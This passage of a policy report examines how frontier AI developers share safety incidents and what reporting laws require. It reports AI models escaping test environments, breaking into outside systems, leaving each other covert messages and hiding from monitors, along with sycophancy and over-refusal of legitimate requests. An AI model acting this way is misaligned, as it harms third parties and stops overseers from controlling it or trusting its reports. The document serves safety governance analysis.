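- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who might be behind them, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
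- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen clearly fits the Forum's categories. A developer's own mistakes are harder to classify. Accidentally grading a model's chain of thought might count as a weakness that compromises safety, but the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody attacking or tricking a model. Irregular's misconfigured machines were a fault in the test environment, not in any model. Members may well interpret the categories broadly. But hospital reporting forms cover incidents, near misses and unsafe conditions, while a developer could contribute to all three of the Forum's categories without describing anything it had done wrong.

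The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security:

- detecting threats and profiling attackers
- making model development safer, for example with training data that fixes a known safety gap
- preparing incident response plans
- designing safety and security tests
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks
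- safety research
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring for misuse, unauthorised access and odd behaviour
- finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems

Suppose one member tells another that its new model can plan a step in making a pathogen that earlier models got wrong. The recipient is allowed to write a test for the same ability and build a filter to block it, but not to use the warning to decide what to train for next. These uses can be hard to separate, because the team that tests a model for dangerous biology may work closely with the team trying to make it better at biology. The Forum has not publicly explained how it would detect a breach or what would happen to the member responsible.

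The Forum has disclosed equally little about its other safeguards. It says it has legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchange secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not published the agreement or explained who inside each company can read a warning, whether a lawyer checks the warning first, or whether the sender's name is removed. The agreement cannot create a legal privilege for the warnings, whatever its terms.

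### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information of the kinds their agreement covers. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The most tangible products the Forum has named are guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a scientist or a criminal might ask, and datasets for testing those answers. It used the agreement to develop both.

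The Forum's claims about the effect of this sharing have grown stronger. In February it said the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer, and by May it said the information had led to actual improvements. It published nothing in between that would let an outsider check the stronger claim.

The Forum has not released the number of warnings, an example of one, the time a warning takes to reach other members, or any measure of what recipients did about it. Working jailbreaks have to stay secret, but publishing the total number of warnings would not reveal them, and some effects would be easy to measure. If a member shared 400 jailbreaks and 30 of them worked on a rival's model, the rival would learn of 30 vulnerabilities and could rerun the whole set a month later to see how many it had fixed. The Forum could publish those figures for all members combined.

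Totals would still not show how evenly the members contribute. Federal inspectors found how few patient safety organizations (PSOs) supply the hospitals' national database, but no inspector has a similar job at the Forum. Its published statements would be consistent with five members only receiving warnings from the sixth, or with all six exchanging warnings every week.

### The developers outside it

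Several important developers are not members of the Forum, including SpaceXAI, the French company Mistral, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Hugging Face and Irregular are not members either, although both were central to the summer's incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum said in February that it meant to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May that it was working on this. As of September 2026, its *Publications* listed no announcement of a pilot, and the last new members listed there were Amazon and Meta in 2024. The Forum could have started a pilot without announcing it, and would have some reason to keep a confidential programme quiet, but a developer that wanted to join would have trouble finding out how.

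Widening the group is hard because each new member could leak a jailbreak or misuse a warning. But companies with small safety teams probably have the most to learn, just as small hospitals and companies gain the most from warnings about cyberattacks. Adding Chinese developers would be especially awkward, because some of the information members now share is about how to catch Chinese companies copying their models.

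### Sharing about copied models

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported from unnamed sources that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, in which a copier trains its own model on answers collected from another company's model. The companies forbid this in their terms of service and wanted help detecting it. The Forum had published an issue brief on the subject that February.

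Pooling would help developers detect copying that is spread across several companies. For example, a copier might open 300 accounts with each of three developers and keep every account's traffic low enough to look ordinary. Each developer sees only its own 300 accounts, but the pattern may become obvious if they compare the accounts' payment details or internet addresses.

There is a safety argument for this sharing, because a copy can pick up some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases it for anyone to download, nobody can take it back. But the companies would also want to stop a copier that kept every safeguard, since it would be selling a cheaper version of their product. The reported trigger was a breach of the terms of service, which can happen whether or not the copy is dangerous. The sharing probably serves both purposes, and the commercial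 one would be enough to explain it.

Because of this, the episode is weak evidence that developers will share their own failures. In the sharing game described earlier, sharing hurts the sender and helps only the rival, but a developer that shares information about copying also helps itself. A copier that learns from Google's model can undercut OpenAI just as well as one that learns from OpenAI's, so OpenAI gains when Google catches it. Reporting an attempted theft also doesn't embarrass a company much. Banks share the addresses of criminals' servers for much the same reasons.

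The companies have been careful even when sharing information about copying. Bloomberg describes an effort to detect it, which fits Meserole's testimony that antitrust worries kept members from discussing countermeasures. Comparing suspicious accounts carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to refuse service to a particular company, which that company could call a boycott. The members' commercial motive would make such an agreement harder to defend.

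### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The best-documented exchange between rival developers was public. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, hoping to find problems that the developer's own tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the outside safeguards that would otherwise have blocked the tests, so each had slightly better access than a paying customer. They published the results on 27 August.

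Each company found weaknesses in its own models or its rival's. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged o3, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before it answers, to be better aligned than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. Anthropic also found that every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

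In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept their errors down but would frustrate users who wanted an answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more. A company that tests only its own models might take their balance between declining to answer and risking an error for granted, and comparing them with a rival's models helps it question that balance.

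The exercise had limits. Each company chose its own tests, so the scores cannot be used to rank the models, and a developer may unknowingly design tests around the weaknesses it already knows how to fix. Many scenarios were artificial. The models were also no longer the newest when the results came out, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 earlier in August. Findings about a model that has already been released can help improve the next model, but they come too late to stop the release.

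Neither company had to disclose its own mistakes, either. A cross-test shows a developer what a rival can find from outside in a few weeks. It would not have revealed that automated graders had been reading the chain of thought, because that mistake happened during training and only the developer had the records. Other companies can learn from such a mistake only if the developer tells them about it. The Hugging Face breach gives some idea of who developers tell.

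### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach, and how

The companies have published enough to reconstruct most of the notifications. The dates below come from the OpenAI technical report on the incident, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's account of its own review.

| Date in July 2026 | Who told whom | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI told JFrog, a software supplier, about a flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited | Private report to the supplier |
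| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin | Public post; it had also told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Private contact, as a customer |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible | Private contact |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its models' part in the breach | Public post |
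| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular, and the affected organisations it could reach, about its separate incidents | Private contact |
| 30 July | Anthropic announced those incidents | Public post |

OpenAI also contacted the owners of other services where its models had used accounts without permission. In its July statement and later updates, OpenAI names suppliers, victims and outside reviewers, but no rival developer, and it does not mention the Forum. It may still have used the Forum's channel, since a confidential warning would not normally appear in a public statement.

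OpenAI linked the breach to its own models only the day before the public disclosure, but it could have shared information about another incident earlier. In late June and early July, models taking a hacking test had taken control of a piece of software on OpenAI's internal network. Staff discovered this on 5 July, took the software offline and told JFrog the next day. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and on 8 July models reached the internet through a different flaw.

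The events of early July were close to a typical near miss for the outside world. If OpenAI had described them to the other members on 6 July, Anthropic might have started checking its own tests 17 days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent Anthropic's April incident, but Anthropic could have found it earlier.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the models had been leaving each other messages, or how much this mattered, so legal fear does not seem to be the main reason this warning was missing. An on-call team had looked into related activity on 27 June and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. As with the harm that hospital staff did not recognise, a channel to rivals is useful only once someone inside the company recognises that there is a lesson to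 share.

The notice to JFrog indirectly helped competitors, because a supplier that fixes a flaw can send the fix to all its customers, which may include other AI developers. Telling Irregular could have had a similar effect, since Irregular also ran tests for Meta. Suppliers can pass on fixes this way without the rivals speaking to each other. They are less likely to pass on what the models did and why, since a supplier like JFrog would have no particular reason to tell its customers.

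Hugging Face also reported a problem to the developers of leading commercial models, both publicly and directly. When it tried to analyse the attack with those models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. OpenAI later gave it access to a programme for trusted defenders.

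Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies had publicly asked for more details than OpenAI had first announced, including how the model had justified its behaviour to itself. Greg Brockman had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying the investigation was still going on. OpenAI then promised a technical report "for everyone" and published it. It also presented the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, and let Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess the models' behaviour independently.

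Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that staff at OpenAI and its competitors were among those asking questions in public. In their view, the investigation would go substantially better because of the public questions. This is a fair point against relying on a closed channel, because six companies' security teams might have missed questions that an academic or a sceptic on social media thought to ask. The public questions may also mean that competitors' staff had no private answers, although researchers who post questions online may not be among the few people who see what the Forum circulates.

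OpenAI appears to have considered its legal position. Its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for its lawyers, which is how companies usually try to make an investigation privileged, though this failed for Capital One. OpenAI then wrote a separate report for publication, much as careful hospitals write two versions of everything. The report was long and detailed enough to teach a rival a great deal, so the lack of a special privilege did not keep the main lessons secret. But it took several weeks, and few companies will put that much work into a near miss that no outsider has noticed.

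### Agreeing on what to withhold

By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were coordinating to limit what they published. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

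OpenAI also published the statement, with the companies' names in the opposite order. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of a coordinated effort with the Trump administration to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

Withholding the details makes sense here because defenders can act without them. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, so defenders can switch to those without knowing the exact flaw. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. But if a developer told a rival that a training mistake had affected a model's chain of thought, without saying what the mistake was, the rival would not know what to fix.

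The statement leaves open how much the two companies told each other. Since both were already talking to the government, they could have agreed on the wording without seeing each other's mathematics. The statement also does not mention the Forum or any other developer. Google, Meta and other developers would need some idea of what to look for to stop their own models from rediscovering the same weaknesses. The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, seems intended for this kind of finding. Officials may have preferred to tell as few people as possible, and the companies pointed out that labs outside the United States also do such research.

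The antitrust risk looks small because the companies agreed to withhold an attack method, not a product. Public accountability is a bigger problem because outsiders can't check the assurance that the findings pose no immediate threat, and those giving it include the companies whose models produced the findings.

### The government's proposed sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. As of early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that the center had opened.

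The government has set up other groups that are easy to confuse with it. In July 2026 the White House announced one that brings AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities (*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, Claims Journal, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would seem best suited to host a sharing centre, has not been prominent in this work. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA was missing from the administration's AI task force, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with critical infrastructure operators.

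AI was still not an official critical infrastructure sector in August, when a report urged the government to make it one, with CISA in charge (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would give developers access to more federal services. It might also help an AI sharing centre get started, since existing centres formed mostly around such sectors.

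Even if the centre opens, its planned job is narrower than its name suggests. Under the Action Plan, it would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It might warn a power company about criminals using a new AI tool, or tell a hospital that its chatbot could be hijacked. A developer that had made an embarrassing mistake in training would have little reason to report it there, and the 2015 cybersecurity Act probably would not protect the disclosure.

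## What AI incident laws require and keep confidential

Developers can choose what they tell each other through the Frontier Model Forum, but California and the European Union require them to report certain incidents to the authorities. New York will also require this from 1 January 2027. These laws cover few of the near misses that rivals could learn from.

### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

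1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

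SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If a model stole $900 million on its own and nobody was hurt, the theft would probably not qualify as catastrophic harm. Only the deception category clearly applies before anyone is harmed, so it is the closest the law comes to requiring reports of near misses.

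The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories and computing threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

The EU's AI Act has a lower bar for harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

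- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident must cause some harm to count as serious, though a single death is enough. In draft guidance on a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) gave "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. Such behaviour becomes a serious incident only if it caused, or is likely to have caused, one of the listed harms.

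Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty covers incidents during a model's development as well as its use, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The deadlines come from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission considers the Code an adequate way to show compliance. Developers that do not follow the Code still have the legal duty but must show compliance another way.

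### Deadlines, recipients and publication

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
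| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | The AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals and other safety information, from 2028 | The Code does not provide for regular publication |
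| Use as evidence | No bar | No bar | Not an admission of wrongdoing, but no bar in the Code |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) confirms that New York's reporting duties begin in January. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the two EU dates.

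The states require very little detail. A California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal for these reports, which the public can also use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

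Samwald and colleagues ask for much more. A developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and the other harms within 15. The first report covers the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. A root cause analysis can come in a later report, which the company must file within 60 days of resolving the incident. This partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's warning that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company already knows the cause.

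### What a report could cost the developer

The state laws let officials refuse a journalist's request for an incident report. But neither law makes the report privileged, and this exemption does not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy. SB 53's duties also "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so someone injured by a model could sue and ask for the report as evidence.

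Unlike the law that protects hospitals' reports, SB 53 has no fine for an official who leaks an incident report. It does require the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports about internal use to staff who need to know.

A report could also expose the developer to a penalty. Suppose a company finds that its model has deceived its monitors in a reportable way, and that staff had skipped a check promised in the company's published safety framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for breaking its framework, and up to $1 million more for failing to report the incident. The company therefore risks $1 million if it reports, and $2 million if it stays silent and the attorney general finds out. On penalties alone, it can expect to pay less by staying silent when the chance of being caught is below one in two.

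New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. If a court treated the failure to report as a repeat violation, a developer that stayed silent would risk $4 million, and silence would be cheaper than reporting only if the chance of being caught was below one in four. A company this large would probably worry more about its reputation and private lawsuits than about these fines. Under both laws, developers with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents but do not face these fines if they don't.

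Samwald and colleagues state that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may reassure a developer's lawyers, but it would not prevent a plaintiff from using the facts in the report. The root cause analysis is the riskiest part, because it must describe any safeguards that failed. A US hospital can keep such an analysis privileged, but a developer that follows the Code must send its own to a regulator. The states' short statements create less legal risk for a company but give the state less information.

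### Whether federal law overrides the states

As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to have replaced the state duties or added a general duty to report AI incidents. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul first signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it cannot repeal them. Wiley Rein describes the act as in tension with the administration's push for comprehensive federal legislation.

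Under both state laws, the state may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule, or even federal guidance, instead of its own requirements if the federal ones are at least roughly as strict. A developer using this option in New York would still have to send the state a copy of each report. There is no clear public sign that California has accepted any federal rule this way. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, described the federal government as still working through many of the same questions.

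### One near miss under three laws

In the earlier near miss, a missing firewall rule let a model under test reach a supplier's live server until an engineer cut the connection. SB 53 would not require the developer to report this, because nobody stole the weights, nobody was hurt, and the model did not deceive anyone, since it used a connection that was already open. From January, the same would be true under the RAISE Act, which uses the same definition. The near miss might influence the company's next assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither law requires the summary sent to the state to mention it.

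It would not be a serious incident in the EU either, because it caused none of the listed harms. Under the Code, developers must consider near misses when they assess their models' risks and include any relevant pattern of them when they report a serious incident, but they do not have to report a near miss on its own. A rival would therefore hear about the missing firewall rule only if the developer chose to share it.

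The case would be much less clear if the model had also deleted log entries to hide the connection from its developer. This would be deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not apply, because the test was of hacking ability. The company would have to decide whether the deletion showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Two careful companies could decide differently, and the one that chose not to report might never have to explain why.

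Some real breaches fall below the states' threshold. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The event would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, so if the Code applied, the first report would have been due no later than 25 July. Such a report would normally be confidential, so the lack of a public report would not show that OpenAI had failed to file one.

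The breach put pressure on California to do more. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). The order cannot change SB 53's definition of an incident, which would take new legislation. By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and companies, but it does not have to consider what counts as an incident.

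### When a warning triggers a duty

A lower reporting threshold would bring more near misses to officials, but it could make developers less willing to talk to each other. The Frontier Model Forum has warned against letting a sharing group trigger reporting duties. New York's law is a good test of that warning because its 72-hour deadline can begin before the company has decided that an incident occurred.

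A developer must report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If OpenAI told Anthropic that an OpenAI model had hidden its actions from a monitor, Anthropic would not have to report it. If Anthropic then searched its own records and found a reportable incident in which Claude had done the same, it would have to tell New York within 72 hours, just as it would if it had found the incident without OpenAI's help. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting would have a reason not to search after such a warning.

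A warning about the recipient's own model could directly start the 72-hour reporting period. Suppose Google found an OpenAI agent running on Google's servers and sent OpenAI logs showing that the agent was hiding its presence there from OpenAI's monitors. Those logs might give OpenAI a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred, so the 72 hours could begin when OpenAI read them. This seems sensible, since otherwise a company could ignore evidence about its own model because it came from a competitor.

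The sender takes a different risk. Whether it must report an incident does not depend on whether it tells a rival, but warning a rival creates a dated record of what it knew. If its lawyers had decided that an incident was too minor to report, but one of its researchers had told competitors that it was "really alarming", the attorney general could use that message against the company. The Forum's warning is therefore mostly right, although taking part in a sharing group does not in itself trigger the duty to report. A researcher who worries that a message could become evidence may write a blander and less useful one.

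The EU Code also requires a developer to reassess its safety framework if a near miss involving its own model "or similar models" is likely to show that one of its models poses an unacceptable risk. A confidential warning from a rival could trigger this reassessment. If the developer then changes its framework, it must explain how and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. A careless explanation could reveal to the AI Office a near miss that the rival had not reported to it.

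The developer could avoid this by describing the general weakness without naming the rival. The requirement is otherwise useful because it makes a company consider what it has learned. A developer that follows the Code would have to act on a serious enough warning about a similar model, whereas a hospital can ignore a warning from its Patient Safety Organization.

### When secrecy undermines a duty

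A confidential channel could also weaken the reporting laws. Suppose a developer's only written account of a deceptive model is a note to its competitors, and a new federal law makes the note privileged. If California's attorney general suspected that the company had failed to report the incident, the state could not obtain the best evidence. Hospitals have fought in court over the same problem with documents that serve both a state duty and a confidential report.

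AI developers have no such privilege today, but the problem could arise if Congress created one without saying how it affects state reporting duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a broad federal privilege might let developers withhold facts the state needs. Congress could avoid this by protecting the analysis that developers send each other while leaving logs and other original records open to regulators.

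SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not use a contract to stop employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. The Forum's confidentiality agreement therefore cannot stop these employees from reporting their own company. The protection seems to cover only disclosures about the employer, so an Anthropic employee who learned through the Forum of a danger at OpenAI might not be protected for reporting it.

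### Whether officials can pass lessons on

Neither state law sets up a way to send one developer's report to the others. California may share reports with its legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list competing developers as recipients. The state's yearly report could help them a little. But if the state received only two incident reports in a year, developers would learn almost nothing from the total, and a useful description of either incident might reveal which company reported it.

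New York has more freedom over what it reports. From 2028, the new office's yearly report must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe a common mistake and how to avoid it, though a yearly report would come too late for most jailbreaks. The office can also consider new rules on reporting or publishing information after an incident, and might use them to require a public account of the lessons. Any account must leave out details that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

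The EU comes closest to a system for spreading lessons. When identifying risks, developers that follow the Code must consider relevant information that the AI Office publishes or sends them. If one company reported a breach caused by a misconfigured test machine, the AI Office could, without naming the company, tell the others to check their machines. But the Code does not require the AI Office to send such warnings, and companies do not have to tell it about near misses, even though a warning about an earlier near miss might have prevented the breach.

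## Whether the hospital model could work for AI developers

No law requires a frontier developer to report an ordinary near miss, so a reporting channel would rely on voluntary reports, as the hospitals' channel does. Congress designed the hospital version for thousands of organisations that make similar mistakes and mostly serve different towns. Frontier developers are few, they compete for the same customers, and some of what they know would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it.

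### How the two industries differ

| | Hospitals | Frontier developers | Consequence for a shared channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Thousands of hospitals; 47 in the median PSO that works with them | Six in the Frontier Model Forum and a few outside it | Readers can guess who wrote a report |
| Similar events | The same errors recur for years at many hospitals | Each company sees many, but they change with each new model | Warnings have to arrive quickly |
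| Value to a rival | Usually low | Sometimes high | Members need limits on use |
| Danger if it leaks | Embarrassment and lawsuits | The same, and sometimes help for attackers | Few people should see the details |
| Victims | Patients, who have medical records | Users or outsiders, who may not know what happened | Somebody has to tell them |
| Lawsuits | Routine malpractice claims | Little history of claims over failed tests, but potentially very large ones | The value of privilege is hard to judge |

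Developers have plenty of incidents to report, and unlike hospitals, they can reproduce a failure. Mills reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not complete any other way. Ten thousand such runs would give Anthropic about 150 attempts to study. A hospital that has overdosed one patient has to wait for other hospitals to report similar cases. Pooled incident counts are therefore less useful to a developer than news of a failure it had not thought to test for.

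News of an AI safety incident goes out of date more quickly than news of a confusing drug label, which can stay in use for decades. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, models used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers between training runs that should have been separate. The earliest of the six happened the previous October. OpenAI may not have known about it for all of those 11 months, but developers replace their models in less time than that.

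The victims also start with less information than patients do. A patient knows which hospital gave the treatment and can ask for the medical record. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into had nothing to do with the test, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion. If a privilege had covered everything Anthropic wrote about the intrusion, the companies might never have learned enough to sue. Other laws already required hospitals to keep records, so the 2005 Act did not have to, but an AI version would need to include that requirement.

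Developers have some advantages over hospitals. Their software logs much of what models do, so they can search for old failures, whereas hospitals never recorded about half of the harm that federal inspectors found. A developer can also improve a filter for every user at once, while a hospital has to change the habits of hundreds of nurses.

### Why removing names would hide little

With six developers, a reader who guesses the source of an anonymous report at random has a one in six chance of being right. If the report mentions that an outside contractor ran the test, and only three of the six use contractors for such tests, the chance rises to one in three.

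The other members can do better, because each knows that it did not write the report. Before reading it, a member has a one-in-five chance of guessing who did. If that member also uses contractors, the detail about contractors leaves only two candidates, and one more detail could identify who wrote the report.

A detail that fits half the members reveals much less about a report's source in a patient safety organization with 47 hospitals than in a group of six developers. With 47 hospitals, a guess based on that detail is right about one time in 24. It takes about five such details to narrow 47 hospitals to one or two, but only two details to narrow six developers that far. These figures assume that every member is equally likely to be the source. If one developer runs half of the industry's hacking tests, a reader who attributes every report on hacking tests to that developer will be right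 about half the time without any details.

An editor could remove more details, but would soon remove the lesson as well. For example, "A model reached a system it should not have reached" could describe an incident at any of the six developers, and would be too general to help them.

More members would make it harder to guess who submitted a report, but would also make leaks more likely. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six members and 38% with 47. A leaked jailbreak that gets a model to give pathogen instructions could do great harm, unlike a leaked hospital note about heparin labels.

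*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, is more optimistic and calls anonymising and pooling incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be right for the many businesses that use AI models, since an insurer could mix thousands of their reports. It seems wrong for the few companies that build the most capable models, because any report could only have come from one of them, however good the software is. The designers of a channel for these companies should assume that members will work out who wrote each report, and should protect the writer in other ways. Nuclear operators already manage without anonymity, since their chief executives hear each other's ratings.

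### Published proposals

The idea of a confidential channel for AI incidents dates back to at least 2021, when *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* suggested letting developers disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. The paper described incident sharing as a collective action problem, because a developer that admits a failure damages its reputation and cannot trust competitors to admit theirs.

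Later proposals differ mostly on who should receive the reports. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a voluntary federal hub modelled partly on NASA's aviation scheme. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supports a similar hub, where contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) favours reporting to trusted bodies in both government and industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests an information sharing and analysis centre for AI and calls for work on safe harbours for companies that share in good faith.

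*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers lead information sharing, because each developer has detailed records of its own failures but knows little about other developers' failures. It acknowledges that insurers have tended to keep such data to themselves when it helps them set prices. PSO rules exclude insurers, and in AI too, insurers would probably be more useful for pressing developers to join, as the nuclear industry's insurer does, than for holding the reports.

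The most detailed plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report cases in which an AI system got into an outside system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected a problem. They would also report some near misses.

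SAFE has no formal safe harbour, so a court could demand SAFE reports as it could most other business documents. Its drafters are counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing. A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. Hugging Face helped to write SAFE but is not in the Frontier Model Forum. In September the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

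### A possible AI safety organisation

An organisation for frontier developers could combine parts of these plans with what other industries have learned. Only Congress could give it a privilege that binds every US court, but developers could set up most of the rest by contract.

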